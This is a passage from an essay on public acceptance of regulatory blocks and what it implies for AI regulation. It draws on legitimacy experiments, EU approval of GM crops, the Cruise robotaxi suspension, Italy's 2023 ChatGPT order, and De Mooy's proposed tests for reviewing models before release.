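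Ordinary citizens were less deferential. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) surveyed 1,476 Dutch people in June 2022 about the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks in food. Participants read about its assessment of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller that some scientists had linked to cancer. Half read that the authority had used independent experts, good data and rigorous methods. Some also read that it had an excellent record of performing well, following the law and acting ethically, and others that its record was poor.

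| What people read about the authority's record | No details of its scientific work | Details of its scientific work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.03 | 4.74 |
| Good | 4.28 | 4.74 |
| Bad | 2.74 | 3.72 |

The figures are average ratings of perceived legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7. Details of the scientific work raised the rating by about 0.7 points overall. Compared with no information about the record, a good record made no reliable difference, but a bad one lowered the rating by more than a point. The details helped most when the record was bad, although they didn't fully offset the drop.

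This is close to what Schmidt would predict. People seem to take decent procedure for granted, so a regulator is blamed for lacking it much more than it is credited for having it. A new AI regulator would benefit from explaining its tests, but avoiding even one hidden conflict of interest should be a higher priority than making its hearings slightly more elaborate. The experiment is limited here too, because 55 per cent of participants were neutral or had no view on glyphosate, and so had no reason to resent the authority's assessment.

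The third study, *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026), added a conflict between an agency and politicians. In it, 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland read about the Food Safety Authority's advice on how restaurants should store aged meat. They learned that their national parliament wanted the advice changed and that the authority had either refused or given in. A separate group in the same survey read about the advice without any political dispute and rated the authority 4.64 out of 7 on average. The average was 4.20 among people who read that the authority had refused to change its advice.

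Whether the authority stood firm or gave in made no reliable difference. Defending the advice on scientific grounds didn't help much either. Perceived legitimacy was 4.13 when the authority offered no defence, 4.21 when it described the evidence and 4.34 when it said that foreign food regulators and the World Health Organization agreed with it. Only the last was a reliable improvement, and it was no longer reliable once Mazepus and Rimkutė allowed for differences between the two countries. Outside endorsement recovered perhaps two-fifths of the legitimacy lost in the political dispute.

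A message expressing care for consumers and their families also raised perceived legitimacy slightly. Everyone answered the questions both before and after seeing it, so some of the increase could have come from answering them a second time.

The Slovak and Finnish results matter more for AI than those from the Dutch councillors. A company whose model has been blocked will look for allies in the legislature, and criticism from those allies may hurt the regulator even if its evidence is strong. An AI regulator could prepare by asking foreign testing bodies to repeat its most important tests before it announces a block. But these experiments had people read a few paragraphs about food, with no personal stake in the decision, while real cases are messier and affect the people involved.

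### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union has one of the world's most thorough procedures for approving genetically modified (GM) crops. Under a 2001 directive and a 2003 regulation, a company submits evidence, the Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion, and the Commission proposes a decision. National governments then vote on it. Without a large enough majority for or against, the decision returns to the Commission. Governments repeatedly failed to reach such a majority, even when the scientists had found no safety problem.

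This went badly with an insect-resistant maize known as 1507. The company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have it approved for growing. The authority gave favourable opinions, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval and only five supported it, but under the weighted voting rules this wasn't enough to reject it. The rules required the Commission to approve the maize, but it held back. In 2017 it asked governments to vote again, and there was no decisive majority either way.

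The public gave governments little reason to follow the scientists. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, about six in ten Europeans disagreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged. Many objections were about the power of seed companies, the protection of organic farms or a sense that the technology was unnatural, and a scientific opinion on safety couldn't address these.

In 2015 the EU began letting national governments ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as those reasons don't contradict the safety assessment. Seventeen countries used this opt-out that year, as did regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom. The Commission also proposed an opt-out for imported GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected it, partly because it would have divided the single market.

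The opt-out was a sensible way to end an argument in which governments had been using doubts about safety to express other objections. Experts continued to assess safety, while elected politicians could act on the other objections. An opt-out would work less well for downloadable AI models, because people can copy a model across a border in minutes, whereas maize mostly stays where it is planted.

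Gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, reopened the dispute. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants, and in 2023 the Commission proposed relaxing them. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed on a text in December 2025. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding would be exempt from most of the GM rules, and governments couldn't ban farmers from growing them. Their seeds would have to be labelled, but food made from them wouldn't. More heavily altered plants, and any edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, would stay under the stricter rules, and governments could still ban farmers from growing them.

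The strict rules did change, though it took more than two decades and a different technology. This history is better evidence about how people respond to approvals than to blocks, because Europeans were refusing something that experts had allowed, and most shoppers had never knowingly bought it or missed it. It still shows that a careful procedure can fail for twenty years if it leaves out the question people are arguing about.

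### Cruise in San Francisco

In California, two agencies run by the governor's appointees regulate driverless cars. Under a 2012 statute, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry paying passengers. Cities can object to a deployment but can't block it.

San Francisco objected strongly in 2023. Its fire department had recorded driverless cars getting in the way of its crews more than 50 times, and protesters were disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. On 10 August, after hours of public comment, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Some disabled people spoke in favour because ordinary drivers had refused to take them. One of the commissioners who voted yes had worked as a lawyer for Cruise.

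Opponents had plenty of opportunity to speak at the hearing, but that doesn't seem to have reconciled them to the decision. The city asked the commission to reconsider. Within days, a group of Cruise cars had blocked a street and another Cruise car had collided with a fire engine. The motor vehicles department asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the department's investigation.

On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had at first shown it footage that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A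 law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had failed to mention the dragging.

Cruise could have asked for a hearing, but two days later it voluntarily stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides in California. Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024.

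The suspension seems to have provoked much less anger than the approval had. It followed an incident with a visible victim, and the regulator could accuse the company of hiding what had happened to her. Passengers could still use Waymo or an ordinary taxi, and many San Franciscans wanted the suspension. For these reasons, it is weak evidence that people accept blocks they dislike.

The department could say that it no longer trusted Cruise's account, without having to prove that the company's cars crashed more often than human drivers, which would have led to a long argument over statistics. A law on frontier models could likewise make misleading the testers a sufficient ground for suspension. The public would probably find that easier to understand than a disputed risk estimate.

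### ChatGPT in Italy

Parliament chooses the four members of Italy's independent data protection authority, the Garante. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets such authorities limit or ban the use of personal data. The Garante said OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and withdrew ChatGPT from Italy almost immediately.

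Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. OpenAI obeyed the order, but many of the people it was meant to protect got around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools that hide a person's location.

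In April the Garante published a list of changes that would allow the service to return. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, four weeks after it had left. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same issues. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

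Both sides could accept a short block with published conditions for lifting it. The Garante could say that it had won protections for Italians, and OpenAI got its users back by adding notices and forms, without retraining its model. Agreeing on conditions would have been much harder if the problem had been something the model could do, such as helping a novice make a virus. The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had less to lose. When the Garante asked DeepSeek about its chatbot in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

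The Italian order is the closest of the three cases to a block on a frontier model, but it affected one country for four weeks, when the product was new and few businesses relied on it. The GM crops had few devoted users, and Cruise served part of one city. Even the Fable 5 order kept the model from its users for less than three weeks. No case shows what people do when a regulator takes away a widely used frontier model for six months. They might find a substitute and forget about the block, or they might put so much pressure on legislators that the regulator loses its powers. The experiments lasted only minutes, so they don't show which is more likely.

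### De Mooy's tests

De Mooy has proposed tests for the secret American framework for reviewing models before release. She accepts that governments may review dangerous models, and asks whether a review follows rules or leaves officials to do as they like. Under her tests, a developer should be able to predict whether officials will review its model, and should know how long the review can last, what decisions are possible and how to challenge the result. The public should learn that a review has restricted a model, even if the technical findings stay secret.

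De Mooy's tests would allow a good deal of secrecy. American officials have long published the encryption key length that brings a product under export control, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She wants something similar for AI, with a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons and tell the developer how to get a restriction lifted.

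The three cases do unevenly on these tests.

| Test | GM crops | Cruise suspension | ChatGPT order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Detailed for the scientists, none for governments' votes | Published grounds for suspension, but no set accident rate | General duties in data protection law, with no standard written for chatbots |
| Time limits | On paper, but the 1507 application outlasted them by years | None for the suspension | 20 days to respond, but no fixed end to the order |
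| Legible outcomes | Clear scientific opinions, followed by votes that settled nothing | Public reasons, with the steps to regain the permits sent to Cruise | Public reasons and a public list of conditions |
| Accountability | Courts, though Pioneer's victory didn't get its maize approved | A hearing and the courts | The courts |

The GM procedure had the most rules and the least success in getting people to accept its results, so passing such tests doesn't guarantee acceptance. That fits the Swedish experiments. Pettit's argument supports the tests better, because a company can't contest a decision if it doesn't know the standard or the reasons. The tests are also useful in practice. ChatGPT returned to Italy quickly because OpenAI knew what it had to change.

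De Mooy's most demanding proposal concerns time limits, where all three cases are weakest. She proposes that if a review runs out of time, the model should be released by default unless officials invoke a law that lets them restrict it. This would stop regulators from blocking a model by doing nothing, as European governments did with maize. But it would also reward developers for handing over evidence slowly, unless the deadline were paused while officials waited. Frances Kelsey used roughly that kind of pause to keep thalidomide off the American market. The default shouldn't apply to downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies.

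She would also require the reviewers to publish yearly figures on how many models they had examined, how long the reviews took and what the results were. If they failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. After repeated failures, Congress would have to decide whether to renew the scheme. Few people would read the figures, but journalists and rival companies would, and they would notice if one firm's models kept passing review in half the usual time.
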